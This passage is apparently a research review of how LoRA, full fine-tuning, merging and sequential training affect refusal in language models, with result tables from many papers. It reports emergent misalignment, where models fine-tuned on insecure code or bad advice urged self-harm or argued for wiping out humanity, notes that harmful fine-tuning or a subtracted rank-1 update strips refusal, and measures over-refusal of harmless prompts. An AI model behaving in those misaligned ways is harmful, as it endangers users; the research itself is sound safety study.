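In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted in three models during ordinary fine-tuning, most sharply in the first pass over the data. Adding a penalty for changing how far the activations extend along the original direction cut Llama-2's average attack success rate (ASR) across several kinds of attack from 61.2% to 28.8%. Applying a stronger penalty early in training and then removing it lowered the rate to 20.5%, with no loss of skill. *RefusalGuard* also aims to preserve the geometry of refusal during fine-tuning.

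Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared each final model's direction with the original's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On Mistral, plain training and replay with supplied answers lowered the similarity by similar amounts, to 0.737 and 0.718, but the model with plain training complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the model with replay complied with 1.0%. Distillation kept the direction almost unchanged, at 0.976, but left the ASR at 46.7%. Similarity didn't track ASR on Llama either, where replay with supplied answers changed the direction the most, to a similarity of 0.827, and gave the lowest ASR.

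They also erased each final model's own refusal direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. On Llama, 71% disappeared after distillation, much as in the original model, but only 6% after replay with supplied answers. The latter model refused nearly everything harmful, apparently without relying on the direction they had extracted. They looked at one layer and 60 prompts, so the refusals may depend on another direction, or on the same kind of direction in a different layer.

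Du and colleagues may well still be right that drift is one way ordinary fine-tuning destroys refusal, and holding the direction in place did help in their tests. But a model trained with replay can refuse without relying on the old direction, so similarity to the original direction is a poor safety test. A developer who accepted only models with a similarity above 0.9 would have rejected the Mistral model that complied with 1.0% of harmful requests and approved the one that complied with 46.7%.

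## Small adapters against full fine-tuning: what low rank protects

Most of the sequential experiments above used LoRA, so they can't show whether low rank itself protects the model. It might, because an adapter can change a weight matrix in far fewer directions than full fine-tuning can, so it has fewer ways to damage the model's existing behavior.

The best evidence for this idea comes from adding safety training after reasoning training, the reverse of the usual order. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught unsafe models that reasoned well to refuse harmful requests, and LoRA preserved their reasoning much better than full fine-tuning did. But a developer who adds a skill to a safe model needs it to keep refusing such requests, and LoRA has a poor record of preserving refusal.

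### Adding refusal to a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Training it to do this often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so developers commonly add a round of safety training at the end. That round tends to lower the model's scores on hard problems, an effect known as the safety tax.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to avoid the tax on three open models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two were built on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and one on Llama, with 8 billion. Their fine-tuning data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. They fully fine-tuned one copy of each model for five passes over the data and trained another copy with LoRA for ten. The adapters had rank 1 and modified the MLP matrices, which process each token separately, but not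 the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens.

They tested every model after every pass. The safety tests were StrongREJECT, which has 310 harmful requests, and BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. Both used the safety model Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The reasoning tests were the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the science questions in GPQA, and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each reasoning score is the average of eight attempts per question.

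Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. The LoRA models became about as safe and stayed close to their original reasoning scores. The 14B model got slightly worse on code and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved a little.

Larger adapters didn't help. On the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning on AIME and the best or nearly the best on GPQA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman then restricted the adapter to one of the three MLP matrices in 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapting 16 middle layers did as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA, but slightly worse on code. Adapting early or late layers gave noticeably worse results.

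I would expect some of the gap between the methods to shrink in a more careful comparison.

Both methods used the same learning rate, but full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one than LoRA, so it might have lost less reasoning ability at a lower rate. Some of the measured loss in reasoning may also be over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to write code unless the test began the answer for them, and that they removed these answer openings because they distorted the comparison. A model that refuses a harmless programming task scores zero on it, even if it can still program.

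### Why surplus rank can do damage

Their explanation is that refusal needs only a small change, and that full fine-tuning makes a much larger one. They measured the size of the change by its stable rank. Any matrix acts along a set of independent directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 12/9, or about 1.3, because one direction dominates. In the 14B model, the weight changes from full fine-tuning had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Rank-1 adapters achieved similar safety, so most of those directions were apparently unnecessary for refusal.

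Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a simple linear model to show how unnecessary directions could do harm. The model starts with weights that are perfect for an old task and then trains on a new one until the error stops falling. The two tasks depend on inputs at right angles to each other, but the new task's data contains a little noise along the old task's directions. The old weights respond to that noise, which adds a small error. Full fine-tuning removes this error by erasing the old weights, which also removes the old ability.

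LoRA has a limited number of directions to spend. It spends them first on the new task, and any surplus goes to erasing the strongest directions of the old ability. If the surplus is Δ, the share of the old ability that disappears is roughly

(σ₁² + … + σ_Δ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≤ Δ / (stable rank of the old ability)

where the σ's now describe the old ability's weights. Suppose refusal needs one direction and the adapter has rank 4, a surplus of three. If reasoning has a stable rank of 100, the loss is at most about 3%. An old ability with a stable rank of 1.2 could lose 83% to a surplus of just one. Too little rank also fails, because the adapter then can't learn the new task. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex.

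Simulations of the linear model matched this. When the old ability had a stable rank of 1.2, no adapter rank did well on both tasks. At a stable rank of 15.5, a narrow range of adapter ranks did well on both, and at 118.5 a wide range did.

The argument is weakest where it extends from this model to real ones. Nobody has measured the stable rank of "reasoning", and real fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes, perhaps long before surplus directions erase anything. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested one prediction by giving the same kind of safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance on three language-understanding tasks. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and so tolerates fewer surplus directions. But Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was also much smaller than the other models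 they tested, which could explain the failure just as well.

The argument also works against LoRA when the order is reversed. If a rank-1 update makes an unsafe model safe, subtracting it is also a rank-1 update and makes the model unsafe again, so low rank can't guarantee that refusal survives. In the linear model, refusal would now be the old ability with a stable rank near 1, the case that tolerates the least surplus.

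### Safety as a separate patch

Ordinary chat models can respond well to LoRA safety training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past refusals) paired with safe answers. They compared these "safety patches" with full fine-tuning, both on the same data and on a mixture that added 12,000 general examples. The table gives the ASR on a separate set of jailbreaks and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both in percent.

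| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | MMLU | Mistral-7B: ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1 | 70.4 | 18.3 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 15.3 | 63.4 | 29.4 | 55.5 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 7.2 | 53.4 |

All three models were safer after LoRA than after full fine-tuning on mixed data, and LoRA needed no general data. LoRA also preserved Qwen's mathematics better, with the score falling from 71.2 to 70.2, compared with 61.4 after full fine-tuning on mixed data. Mistral, however, scored slightly higher in both knowledge and mathematics after the mixed-data training.

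The MMLU scores of 9.3% and 6.3% are too low to be explained by lost knowledge, since guessing among four options would give about 25%. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that these models frequently refused harmless instructions. Here too, much of what LoRA preserved was probably the tendency to answer.

The result also depends on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, LoRA reduced the ASR to 29.4% on Qwen and 11.2% on Llama, while full fine-tuning on the same safety data reduced it to 16.0% and 6.5%. When an adapter changes the model less, the model can also learn less from the safety data.

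Safety work usually comes in rounds, as testers find new jailbreaks and developers respond. Mou and colleagues imitated this by splitting 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and training on one group after another. Over the three rounds, Qwen's attack success rate fell to 32.6%, 21.7% and then 14.6%, and Llama's to 10.8%, 5.8% and 1.5%, while both lost less than one point on MMLU. Full fine-tuning with DPO left both models less safe than with LoRA. The two runs differed in training method as well as in rank, so we can't attribute the gap to LoRA alone.

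Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA places safety in directions nearly at right angles to those the model already uses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a similar tendency, though the difference from full fine-tuning was sometimes small. When they removed the parts of an adapter that overlapped with the original weights' 64 strongest directions, safety fell, and they had to enlarge the rest of the adapter to restore it. This improved the trade-off on AIME and GPQA but slightly worsened it on HumanEval, so some of the overlap was evidently useful.

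### Adding a skill to a safe model

LoRA gives much less protection in the usual order, as we saw with Alssum and colleagues' mathematics adapter and most adapters in the six-order experiment.

In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher case. They taught two safe models to follow detailed instructions, using 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. They added the harmful examples because harmless data alone had inconsistent effects in preliminary runs. With rank-16 adapters, the ASR rose from 2.7% to 60.6% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.5% to 48.9% on Gemma-3-4B.

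*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results. LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%, but when 5% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate reached 94% to 96%. An adapter can therefore leave refusal intact, but a developer can't predict from its rank whether it will.

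Marchenko Breneur and colleagues propose correcting the adapter after it is trained. They subtract the weights of the raw pre-trained model from those of the aligned one to find roughly the directions in which alignment training changed the model. They then split the adapter into parts that lie inside and outside those directions, keep the inside part, and shrink the rest, shrinking larger parts more. On Llama, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.6% to 1.7%, while the average instruction-following score fell from 83.0 to 79.2, still above the original 73.6. On Gemma, the ASR fell to 1.4% and the average score rose slightly.

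The adapter has rank 16 before and after the correction, so rank can't account for a difference of almost 59 points. The correction changed the direction and size of the update. The choice of correction also matters. An older method, SafeLoRA, projects selected parts of the adapter onto similar alignment directions. It cut the ASR to 4.0% on Gemma but left it at 62.1% on Llama.

These experiments did not include a fully fine-tuned model for comparison, so LoRA may have done less damage than full fine-tuning would have. They show only that low rank is not enough to keep a safe model safe.

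### Forgetting across eight domains

LoRA also forgets when the old ability has nothing to do with safety. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, trained five models on eight kinds of text in sequence, including medical abstracts, financial text and books. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After all eight rounds, perplexity on the earlier domains was worse than before any of the training:

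| Model | Average increase in perplexity on earlier domains |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 19.5% |

On GPT-2, medical training first lowered medical perplexity by 9.8%. Training on the next domain raised it to 32.5% above its original level, and it was still 22.6% above that level at the end. A lower learning rate reduced the final increase to 10.2%. Cutting the rank to 2 did not prevent the loss, as earlier domains were still 14.5% worse on average.

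Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling the existing weights instead of adding an adapter. Their method improved performance on the earlier domains by 6.6% to 12.9%, but the model learned somewhat less. In a single round of medical training on GPT-2, the method lowered perplexity by 5.1%, compared with 7.4% for LoRA at the same learning rate.

They attribute LoRA's forgetting to new output directions that the original matrix couldn't produce. That can't be the full explanation, because a large square weight matrix normally has full rank and can already produce every direction. Their measurements are more persuasive. After sequential fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions of the LoRA-trained weights overlapped with the original ones by only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 for rescaling.

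A theoretical analysis also suggests that the size of an adapter matters more than its rank. Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, studied a linear classifier whose old and new inputs are at right angles. They define forgetting as a smaller margin on the old data, where the margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival, relative to the size of the weights. In the simplest case this gives

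new margin = old margin / √(1 + (‖BA‖ / ‖W‖)²)

An adapter half as large as the original weights would shrink the margin by about 11%. Rank doesn't appear in the formula, as long as it is high enough for the number of new classes. A stronger penalty on large weights keeps the adapter small and reduces forgetting, but the classifier then learns the new task less well. We can't conclude much about refusal from this model, though, because its adapter has no effect on old inputs, so the classifier never makes new errors on them.

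### Small adapters with broad effects

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on data such as insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes models that told users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity.

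Betley and colleagues discovered that training models to write code with hidden security flaws can make their answers misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers became misaligned, compared with 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which was trained with a rank-32 adapter. Turner, Soligo and their colleagues later produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues did the same by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice.

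That adapter had a low rank but a large multiplier. Rao and colleagues set its scaling constant α to 256, which multiplied the product BA by 256. The multiplier α/r was 2 for the rank-16 adapters of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues.

Two experiments that varied the adapter rank showed opposite trends in misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each on insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophantic answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

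| Experiment | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | 10.4% | – | 7.4% | – | 5.1% | 1.3% | – |
| Nghiem and colleagues, average | – | 7% | – | 23% | – | – | 29% |

Full fine-tuning continued both trends. On insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers only about 0.3% of the time. But on a dataset of subtly wrong professional advice, Nghiem and colleagues found that full fine-tuning increased Qwen2.5-7B's rate of misaligned answers to 28–34%, from 12–18% with rank-16 adapters.

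Drake and Eberstadt offer an explanation that could resolve part of the conflict. A small adapter may lack the capacity to learn the specific habit of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a direction already in the model that is associated with malicious behaviour in general. In line with this, their rank-1 model was the most misaligned but wrote insecure code in only 1.4% of its answers, compared with 5.4% at rank 64. When the data is openly harmful, a large model becomes misaligned even with full fine-tuning, which produced 22% misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice.

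The explanation is not conclusive. Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at low rank in Qwen 7B and 14B, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Nghiem and colleagues ran each combination of model, dataset and rank only once. Drake and Eberstadt calculated misalignment rates over all answers, while Nghiem and colleagues excluded code, refusals and incoherent text. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.

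Researchers also disagree about what the training does inside the model. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that it erodes earlier alignment, so the model drifts back towards its pre-trained state. Drake and Eberstadt found this drift, but it was about as large in models trained on secure code, which hardly misbehaved, as in those trained on insecure code. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved the model in the malicious direction.

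Rao and colleagues found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign the model, but further bad training could misalign it again once the safe and risky answers were matched in length. The model had seemed resistant to that training when the safe answers were much longer.

They also ran StrongREJECT, the same refusal test that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, and saw no strong sign of the problem. The misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while their responses to harmful requests stayed largely the same. A developer who tested only refusal could therefore approve a rank-1 adapter that gives ordinary users dangerous advice.

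## Continue training, retrain or merge: a direct comparison at the Allen Institute for AI

A developer with a working chat model and a new dataset can train the model further, retrain it on the old and new data together, or train a separate model on the new data and merge the two. *Merge to Learn* (Morrison, Smith and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares all three methods on the same model with the same data. It uses full fine-tuning throughout, so it doesn't test adapters. The merged models refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained the other two ways, but they gained less in every skill, and one of the three skills disappeared.

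They started from the raw pre-trained Llama 2 7B and turned it into a general chat model, Tülu, with 275,464 examples of everyday instructions. They first removed about 50,000 examples of science, code and refusals from the collection, to leave the model plenty of room to improve. Then they added three skills:

- Science: 61,349 tasks on understanding research papers
- Coding: 156,526 programming requests with answers
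- Safety: 66,161 harmful prompts, each with a refusal written by GPT-4

The safety set had no harmless prompts, so nothing in it taught the model when not to refuse.

### How the merge works

For each skill, Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the raw Llama 2 on that skill's data alone. They subtracted the raw model to get a task vector and added the vector to Tülu with a weight ω:

θ(final) = θ(Tülu) + ω[θ(skill) − θ(pre-trained)]

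The vector therefore comes from one model and is added to another. Tülu never trains on the new skill, and the vector includes no changes from general chat training.

If a developer has held-out examples, they can try several values of ω and keep the best. For other cases, Morrison and colleagues propose a simple rule, where |D| is the number of examples for the skill and |G| the number for the general model:

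ω = |D| / |G|

This gives 0.22 for science, 0.24 for safety and 0.57 for coding. The rule worked well in their tests, but it depends only on dataset size. Coding gets more than twice the weight of safety only because its dataset is larger. A skill dataset bigger than the general one would get a weight above 1, even though Morrison and colleagues found that weights below 1 work better than 1.

### What each method costs

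The table gives the training steps for each method, with 128 examples per step.

| Skill added | Merging | Continued training | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 479 | 1,005 | 11,766 |
| Safety | 517 | 1,551 | 12,311 |
| Coding | 1,223 | 3,669 | 14,429 |
| All three | 0 extra | 2,219 | 4,732 |

The first three rows count five trial runs each for continued training and retraining, because the developer has to find out how much new data to use. Merging needs only one run, and trying another ω takes almost no compute. Merging's advantage is smaller if each method is run only once. One retraining run with all the science data would take about 2,630 steps, more than five times as many as merging, and one continued run on the same data would take exactly as many steps as merging.

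The zero in the last row applies only if the three vectors already exist. Training them takes 479 + 517 + 1,223 = 2,219 steps, the same as continued training. Merging saves more when the developer adds a fourth skill, because only the fourth vector then needs training.

### Results with all three skills

Scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The safety score averages results on HarmBench, the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model complied with, which equals 100 minus the over-refusal rate.

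| Model | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Continued training | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Merging | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The continued model scored 99.8 for safety largely because it refused so much, and it scored only 16.0 for harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, it scored 37.0, down from Tülu's 74.2. After continued training on the safety data alone, the score was 4.7. Refusals probably explain much of this decline, but not necessarily all of it, since continued training on science, which involved no refusal data, also cut the score to 17.0.

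The merged model was more useful but less safe. It scored 72 on HarmBench, complying with about 28% of the harmful requests, while the retrained model scored 85 and the continued one scored 99.5.

Part of the difference in over-refusal comes from how strongly safety training was applied. The continued and retrained models received all the refusal data, while the merged model received its safety vector at about a quarter of full strength. In separate runs that added only safety, Morrison and colleagues tried five amounts of data, or five weights for merging, and chose the best balance between safety and answering harmless prompts. The retrained model then answered 59.6% of the harmless prompts, with a safety score of about 94, while the merged model answered 92.8% and scored 86.8. This tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the continued model still answered only 14.8%.

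Retraining might have done better with paired harmful and legitimate prompts, like those in the political-persuasion experiment.

The merged model had the highest general score of the four because its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, rose from 48.3 to 65.9. Its reasoning score fell from 44.8 to 37.8 and its school maths score from 32.5 to 27.5. It averaged 37.7 on reasoning, maths and general knowledge, slightly below the continued model's 39.2 and well below Tülu's 42.3. Over three-quarters of the continued model's drop in the general score came from AlpacaEval. Whether merging preserves general skills better than continued training therefore depends heavily on which skills are included in the average.

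### Adding safety is different from keeping it

These results mostly show how well each method adds refusal to a model that lacks it. They provide much less evidence about whether a safe model will keep refusing after it gains another skill, which is what a developer with such a model wants to know.

Tülu's safety score was 50.3 before merging, 50.9 after adding only the science vector, and 50.5 after adding only the coding vector. Tülu had little refusal training to lose, so these stable scores are weak evidence that merging preserves it.

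Merges that include the safety vector are a better test. The safety vector alone brought the score to 89.3. The score was 89.1 with the science vector added, 85.0 with the coding vector added, and 84.0 with both. The coding vector lowered the score by about four points, even though its data was harmless. It also raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 90.0% to 92.4%, so it seems to have made the model a little less likely to refuse prompts in general. The order of the skills cannot matter, because the vectors are added together.

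A loss of four points is small. In the six-order experiment, training on code first raised Llama-3's ASR by almost 25 points, but the models, data and tests were too different for a direct comparison. Morrison and colleagues do not report what happens when a safe model continues training on science or code, so their experiment can't show that merging keeps safety better than sequential training does.

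### Two vectors that damage a third skill

The merged model scored 26.6 on science, slightly below the score before the science vector was added. To find out why, Morrison and colleagues merged the vectors one at a time and in pairs.

| Vectors added to Tülu | Science | Coding | Safety | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Science | 34.8 | 36.1 | 50.9 | 98.0 |
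| Safety | 25.6 | 36.9 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Coding | 24.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 98.0 |
| Science and safety | 31.6 | 38.5 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Science and coding | 32.1 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 98.4 |
| Safety and coding | 18.8 | 45.2 | 85.0 | 92.4 |

Safety alone lowered the science score by 2.2 points and coding alone by 2.9. Together they lowered it to 18.8, compared with the 22.7 expected if the two effects had added up.

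The science vector still raised the science score, by 7.0 points when added to Tülu and by 7.8 when added on top of the other two vectors. The final score was low because the safety and coding vectors together had already lowered it so much. A developer who tested each vector alone would have seen two small losses, but not the large loss from combining them.

TIES and DARE, the two merging methods that trim task vectors to reduce interference, did not solve the problem. The three-skill model scored 28.0 on science with TIES and 24.7 with DARE. Its safety scores were 82.7 and 84.7, close to the plain merge's 84.0.

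Interference is less serious when a developer adds one skill and can tune its merging weight, ω. With ω chosen on held-out science questions, merging scored 38.2 on the science test, slightly above retraining's 37.8. Its general score was 47.1, compared with 50.6 for retraining and 33.7 for continued training. The same group's later BAR system (2026) routes between separate experts instead of adding up their weights.

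### Mixing data or merging models

Morrison and colleagues left out the later stages of alignment training, in which models learn from judgements of which answer is better. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training. They aimed to make two already aligned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, more helpful, honest and harmless at once.

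They used ten datasets of preferred and rejected answers, sorted into five groups by which of the three qualities the judges had considered. They either mixed the data and trained a single model with DPO, or trained a separate model on each group and merged the models. They compared three ways of choosing the data mixture with twelve existing merging methods and a thirteenth of their own, RESM. For each layer, RESM finds the strongest directions in each model's weight change and rotates them so that different models' directions no longer overlap. It then adds them up, scaling each model's contribution based on its unusually large weight changes.

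The table shows the strongest data mixture overall, the plain average of the models, and RESM. "Safe" is the share of safe responses to 1,817 harmful prompts from Salad-Bench. "Answered" is the share of 1,319 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench that the model answered. "Honest" is the share of 500 answers that contained no hallucinations (invented facts).

| Training | Llama: safe | Llama: answered | Llama: honest | Mistral: safe | Mistral: answered | Mistral: honest |
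|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 57.8 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 61.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing data. On Mistral, RESM improved both safety measures, though honesty fell slightly. On Llama, RESM was a little less safe than the best data mixture, and also less safe than the original model. It came out ahead mainly because it answered many more harmless prompts.

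Their overall score doesn't show this because it averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and "harmlessness" is itself an average of the safe and answered columns. For RESM on Llama, the three gains were 1.4%, 8.8% and 34.7%, an average of about 15%. The harmlessness gain came entirely from reduced over-refusal, since safety on harmful prompts had fallen. The reduction still benefits users, because the original model refused 73% of the harmless prompts.

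The honesty test measures behavior other than refusal, but it has only 500 prompts. Its margin of error is about four points either way, which is larger than most of the differences between the methods in the table. Larger effects appeared in the separate models, where training Mistral on data that rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness lowered its honesty score from 62.2 to 50.6. A model can therefore become safer by one measure while inventing more facts.

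### Preference training in sequence

Yang and colleagues also tested sequential training, which bears more directly on retention. They trained each model with DPO on data about helpfulness and honesty, then helpfulness and harmlessness, then helpfulness alone. They compared the final model with merges that started from the original aligned checkpoint.

| Model | Llama: safe | Llama: answered | Mistral: safe | Mistral: answered |
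|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| After stage 1 | 90.9 | 39.8 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| After stage 2 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| After stage 3 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 |
| RESM | 89.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 87.7 |

Sequential training gave safer responses to harmful prompts than RESM on both models. It also beat every other merge on Mistral and all but one on Llama. The exception, Model Stock, scored 91.3 but answered only 29.0% of the harmless prompts, so the merged model had barely changed from the original. The other Llama merges ranged from 85.8 to 89.6.

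The gap of about one point between sequential training and RESM could be noise. The gap of almost five points between sequential training and the weakest merge on Llama is less likely to be noise.

When the second stage included safety data, sequential training kept refusal at least as well as merging did. This counts against the idea that merging keeps refusal better simply because the parts were trained separately. But it doesn't show that sequential training is safe in general, because the safety data and DPO, which holds a model close to its starting point, gave protection that ordinary skill training lacks.

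### When updates conflict

Several papers from 2026 investigate why some updates damage older skills and others don't. The ones discussed below measured knowledge, maths, code and similar abilities, not refusal. Their findings help explain interference, but any conclusion about safety is an extrapolation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, tested whether a developer can predict forgetting from the weights. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on one task after another. For each layer's update Δ, they computed C = ΔᵀΔ, which records the inputs that the update responds to and how strongly. The conflict between two updates is then, leaving out a tiny constant,

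γ = [tr C₁ + tr C₂ − 2 tr((C₁^½ C₂ C₁^½)^½)] / (tr C₁ + tr C₂)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If both updates respond to the same inputs with the same strengths, γ is 0. If one responds only to the first input and the other only to the second, γ is 1.

The mismatch between a new update and everything the model had already learned tracked forgetting most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking. The correlation was 0.48 for the size of the update and only 0.30 for the average conflict between pairs of task updates. The mismatch's correlation with forgetting rose with model size, from 0.16 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.86 at 14 billion. Checking a new skill against each old skill in turn is therefore a poor substitute for checking it against the current model. Morrison and colleagues' science score shows the same problem, because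 the damage appeared only once two vectors were in the model together.

However, the measure would be a poor safety test. An update and its exact reversal have the same C, so their conflict is 0, and an update that exactly undid a model's safety training would score as fully compatible with that training.

Wang and colleagues used the conflict score to control a new merging method, which corrects the merge more strongly in layers where the updates conflict. The table compares average scores after two kinds of sequence, one with 14 academic subjects and one with maths followed by code.

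| Test | Plain sequential | Sequential with replay | Their merge | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 subjects, 8B model | 55.2 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| 14 subjects, 14B model | 60.4 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 68.6 |
| Maths and code, 1.7B model | 51.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Maths and code, 14B model | 70.4 | 75.9 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

Merging outperformed plain sequential training in every comparison. Compared with sequential training that used replay, it did better on the 14 subjects, equally well with the smaller maths-and-code model and worse with the larger one. As in the earlier results, the size of merging's advantage depends on whether the sequential model has any protection against forgetting.

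Qiu, Liao and colleagues (2026) also try to reduce damage from repeated merging in *SAFE-Merge*, but "safe" in the title refers to preserving general knowledge. They tested image classifiers and a small language model.

### Learning the update on an earlier model

Morrison and colleagues tried continuing Tülu's training on a skill and then scaling down the resulting change, which should do less harm than continued training at full strength. It still lowered general performance and worsened over-refusal more than adding a vector learned on the raw Llama 2 did. They suspected that the skill data was too different from Tülu's earlier training data. Mixing in an equal amount of general data improved both the science and general scores.

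Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a small model with two parts, A for an old skill and B for a new one, and a gate that divides each input between them. Suppose the gate sends a share ε of the new skill's data through part A. Training on the new skill then changes the two parts in the ratio

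change to A / change to B = ε / (1 − ε)

After heavy training on the old skill, the gate gives part A extra weight even for inputs that belong to B. If ε is 0.4, part A changes two-thirds as much as part B, compared with only a ninth as much on an earlier checkpoint where ε is 0.1. An update learned on the earlier checkpoint should therefore do less damage to the old skill.

Their method, grafting, uses the same formula as Morrison and colleagues' merge, with an earlier checkpoint as the "donor". An optional step removes the changes most likely to disturb old abilities. They taught Qwen3 models hard maths problems and tested for forgetting with three sets of maths contest questions. On the 1.7B model, grafting beat both ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. On the 8B model with step-by-step reasoning, grafting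 and scaled-down ordinary fine-tuning each beat self-distillation.

On OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, the raw pre-trained model was a better donor than any checkpoint from later training, and some earlier pre-training checkpoints were better still. The optional removal step helped most when Wu and colleagues taught a model 1,125 invented facts. Removing 0.1% of the update's directions kept accuracy on the new facts at 99.5% and contest performance at or above its original level.

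The donor's lack of alignment could help or hurt safety. A skill vector learned on an unaligned model might leave the refusal weights mostly unchanged, since training never had to work around them. But that training doesn't reward the model for preserving refusals either. The closest evidence is still Morrison and colleagues' coding vector, which they learned on a raw model and which lowered safety by about four points.

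### Sequential training without the forgetting

Other recent work suggests that forgetting isn't an inevitable result of training in sequence. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, present Subspace Tuning, which lets training change a weight matrix only in its weakest directions. If the columns of U and V are the strongest output and input directions, each proposed change ΔW becomes

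(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

They usually protected 99% of the directions. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that leaves 41 directions for new learning.

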